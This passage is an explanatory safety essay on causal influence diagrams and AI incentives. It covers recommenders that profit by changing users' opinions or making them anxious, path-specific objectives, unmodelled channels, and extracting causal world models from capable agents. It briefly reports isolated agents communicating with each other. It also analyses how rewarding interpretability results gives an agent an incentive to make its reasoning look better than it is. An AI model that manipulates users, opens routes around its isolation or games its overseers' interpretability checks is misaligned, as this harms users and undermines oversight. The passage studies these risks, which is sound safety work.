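In the example with two posts, such a model could learn from past clicks that the stirring post is worth 0.7. If stirring posts stopped changing opinions, their click rate would fall to 0.4. A refitted model would predict the lower rate, and the recommender would switch to the calm post. The recommender was therefore relying on the change of opinion, even though the ordinary diagram has no path for it.

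The same diagram fits a recommender that avoids this problem because its predictions come from another source. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the graphical criterion is reliable only if no arrows enter the mechanisms of non-decision variables. A path between mechanisms can indicate a bad incentive but doesn't prove there is one. A path-specific recommender that simulates opinions under the calm post might also behave differently if calm posts began to change opinions, but it still wouldn't gain by changing them.

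### A route that nobody drew

An arrow is direct only relative to the variables in the diagram. The arrow from post to click covers every way a post can attract clicks except by changing opinions. The absorbing post, for example, has a click rate of 0.6 among users whose opinion hasn't changed. Suppose the rate is that high because the post makes people anxious, and would be 0.4 without the anxiety.

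If the designer protects only opinions, the absorbing post scores 0.6 and the calm post 0.5, so the recommender picks the absorbing post and makes its users anxious. If the designer adds anxiety to the diagram and protects it too, the absorbing post scores 0.4 and the calm post scores higher. The first diagram contains no false arrow, and the proof that there is no incentive to influence opinions is still valid, but it doesn't cover anxiety.

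Capable agents make this problem worse because they can find routes that their designers never considered. In the OpenAI incidents of July 2026, for example, agents that were supposed to be isolated communicated with each other. A diagram of the intended setup would have had no arrows between them.

Whether training reinforces such a route depends on where the reward comes from. An agent that trains entirely in a simulator without the route gains nothing by looking for it. But if the reward comes from the real system, or from a simulator with a bug, training reinforces any behavior that earns more reward.

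Farquhar and colleagues' training procedure offers some protection. It overwrites the delicate state at every step, so a missing arrow into that state does no harm. But the procedure can fail when another variable carries the same effect. Suppose stirring posts change users' opinions, which leads them to follow partisan accounts, but the simulator treats the new follows as a direct effect of the posts. The recommender can then gain from changed opinions through the follows.

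### What the theory doesn't cover

The complete graphical criteria apply to a single decision. A related criterion identifies observations that an agent could do without, and Carey tried to extend it to diagrams with several decisions. Existing proofs work when the agent can optimise its decisions one at a time in some order. In other diagrams, an agent may encode information in one action and recover it from a later one, so an observation that looked necessary may not be. The general case remains open.

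The criteria also give only yes-or-no answers. Carey found this inadequate for analysing shutdown, where safety depends on exactly how one variable responds to another. The thesis recommends starting from a safety problem and using incentive concepts where they help, instead of developing the concepts first and then looking for applications.

Another assumption, made by Kenton and colleagues, is that every agent responds optimally to every change in a mechanism. A system that learns too slowly to respond may not look like an agent, however much influence it has.

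Even an optimal training process may produce a network with a different goal from the one in the diagram. By Kenton and colleagues' definition, the agent is usually the training process together with the policy, because a finished policy with frozen weights doesn't adapt when its actions begin to have different effects. They compare such a policy to a thermostat. If someone rewired the heater to cool the room, the thermostat would work as before, but designers who knew about the change would have built a different thermostat. The diagram therefore describes what training selects for, and can't show whether a network has learned to run to the end of the level instead of collecting the coin.

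### Learning the diagram from data

Causal discovery methods infer a causal graph from data. Observations alone often can't determine which way an arrow points. *Causal Discovery in the Era of Agents*, a 2026 paper, warns that these methods often return graphs that are only partly determined and easy to read too much into. Leaving out a variable or recoding survey answers can change the result. The paper recommends using language models to help people prepare data and choose an algorithm, but not as a source of causal evidence.

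When a diagram is used to identify an agent's incentives, a wrongly missing arrow is more dangerous than a superfluous one. If an algorithm omits an arrow for lack of data, the diagram could lead its users to conclude that the agent has no incentive to influence a variable when it does.

Causal discovery usually starts from a list of variables. Causal representation learning also tries to find the variables themselves from raw input such as images. According to *CausalVAE as a Plug-in for World Models* (2026), models that predict how an environment will change tend to mix its causal factors together in their internal states. The paper's method adds a component that arranges these factors in a causal graph, which improved predictions under changed conditions.

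*Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations* (2026) found that when models could observe everything, having the correct graph made no difference to their errors in new conditions, once the comparison used matched data. The graph did help when models could observe only part of the environment. But learning a reliable causal representation from correlated, low-level sensors with few interventions proved "practically intractable". A recommender has a similar problem, since it observes clicks and can't set anyone's opinion.

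### Do capable agents already have a causal model?

A designer might instead try to extract a causal model from the agent. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) proved that an agent must have learned such a model if it makes good decisions under a wide enough range of changes to its environment. Their proof recovers the model by finding the points where the agent's decision changes.

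*Math for AI safety* (2026) introduces the idea with an agent that chooses between two treatments. To add numbers, suppose the first treatment works only for bacterial infections, the second works only for viral ones, and 80% of patients have a bacterial infection, so the agent chooses the first. An experimenter then tells the agent that a random fraction $r$ of all patients now have a viral infection, whatever they had before. The best choice changes when $0.8(1-r)$ falls below one half, which happens at $r = 0.375$. Someone who sees the agent switch at that point can calculate the original 80%. To find out whether vaccination affects the type of infection, the experimenter can set every patient to vaccinated, then to unvaccinated, and see whether the switching point changes.

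For almost all diagrams that meet the theorem's conditions, optimal decisions under all such changes determine the entire graph upstream of the utility, along with its probabilities. If the agent's decisions are slightly worse than optimal, the recovered probabilities are slightly wrong and weak arrows may be missing. A missing arrow could again lead the designer to rule out an incentive that exists.

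The theorem requires the agent to cope with changes to every variable in the environment, which no existing system does. It also assumes that the agent's action doesn't affect the environment, so it doesn't apply to a recommender that changes opinions. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) removes this second assumption.

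Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, studied agents that pursue many goals in one environment. A tester asks the agent to commit to one of two goals. In one, an action must lead to a particular state at most $k$ times in a series of attempts, and in the other it must do so more than $k$ times. The value of $k$ at which the agent's choice changes gives an estimate $\hat P$ of the action's true probability $P$ of leading to that state. If the agent can pursue goals with up to $n$ parts, and its chance of success is always at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible, then

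$$|\hat P - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

With $n = 101$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the error is at most about 0.07 when $P$ is one half. When $P$ is 0.001, the error can be almost 0.005, nearly five times $P$. An agent can therefore be very capable and still know little about rare effects, including ones that a designer would want to prevent.

The method also worked in a small random environment with 20 states and five actions, even though the agents failed completely at some goals. But Richens and colleagues proved that an agent can be optimal for immediate outcomes even if its policy reveals nothing about these probabilities. MONA trains an agent one step at a time, so this method may not be able to extract a model from the agents it produces.

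*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) extended the result to agents that act partly at random and do well only on average. These agents' behaviour reveals what would happen if someone took an action, but generally not what would have happened in the same case under a different action. So even a perfectly extracted model might lack the counterfactual that a path-specific objective needs. Carey adds that agents have less reason to learn such counterfactuals, because these counterfactuals combine situations that can never occur together.

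### Why the designer may not be able to read it

Richens and Everitt argue that designers could extract an interpretable causal model from any sufficiently capable and robust agent and use it in safety methods that require one, but the theorems establish less than this.

The tester must already know the variables, so these tests can't find a channel missing from the designer's list. Someone who hasn't thought of anxiety, for example, can't set a goal that involves it. The number of goals to test also grows with the number of actions and the square of the number of states. It is roughly 100,000 for 20 states, five actions and goals with 50 parts. Thirty yes-or-no variables would give more than a billion states.

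The results of Richens and colleagues also assume that the agent observes the whole state, but a recommender never observes users' opinions. Nayebi shows that an agent that observes only part of the state must store whatever information it needs to predict the outcomes its goals depend on. But different hidden processes can produce the same observations, so a capable recommender's memory need not contain anything that corresponds to a user's opinion.

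*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion for agents in general. Several models can explain the same behaviour but lead to different actions in a new environment, so past behaviour often gives only a range of possible actions there.

Researchers can also look inside the network. Richens and Everitt describe a language model trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Its internal activations represented the board, and when researchers altered that representation, the predicted moves changed to match. But the researchers knew what to look for because the squares of an Othello board are easy to list. Carey notes that an agent's knowledge is often spread across thousands or millions of weights, where it is hard to find or change.

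Using an interpretation of the network's internal workings to set the agent's reward creates another problem. Ward and colleagues draw the diagram for a person who bases feedback on such an interpretation. A path runs from the internal workings through the interpretation to the reward, so the agent has an incentive to make its reasoning look better than it is. A designer who wants a faithful causal model would do better to extract it without rewarding the agent for the result.

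### Which influence is legitimate?

Choosing which variables to protect is partly an ethical decision. Ward and colleagues discuss defining manipulation as influence that is intentional and covert. A commenter replied that nobody can say what is covert without relying on social norms, because anything can appeal to someone's biases. A path-specific objective avoids having to decide what is covert by removing the agent's intention to influence, but this also removes the incentive for open persuasion.

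A serious objection is that people often judge influence by how it works, not by what it changes. A recommender could change someone's mind about a vaccine by showing them trial results or by frightening them, and both effects pass through the same opinion node. To reward only showing the trial results, the designer would have to add nodes for evidence and fear and judge how much each post relies on them. Even that might not be enough, because evidence of a real danger should frighten people. A designer who can make these judgements reliably has already solved much of the problem of writing a good reward.

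The usual reply is that naming a variable to protect is easier than ranking its possible values. Ten political positions can be ranked in more than 3.6 million ways, but whether a recommender should get clicks by moving people between them is one yes-or-no question. Supporters of rival parties could agree on the answer without agreeing on any ranking. A list of protected variables is also short enough for users or regulators to read and dispute.

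This reply is convincing for party politics but not for every delicate state. Most people would agree that a system shouldn't be indifferent to whether a user's eating disorder gets better or worse. Even if that preference is hard to turn into a reward, protecting the variable would leave it out of the agent's objective.

The choice of default raises ethical questions even when everyone agrees on what to protect. Suppose a user already reads only one side of every political argument. If the default is their present feed, the recommender scores posts as though that feed will go on shaping their opinions. If the default is a random selection, it scores posts for the opinions they might form by reading more widely. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that path-specific objectives don't fix echo chambers, and under either default the recommender has no incentive to get this user out of one. But the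 two defaults can favour different posts, and data can't determine which default is right.
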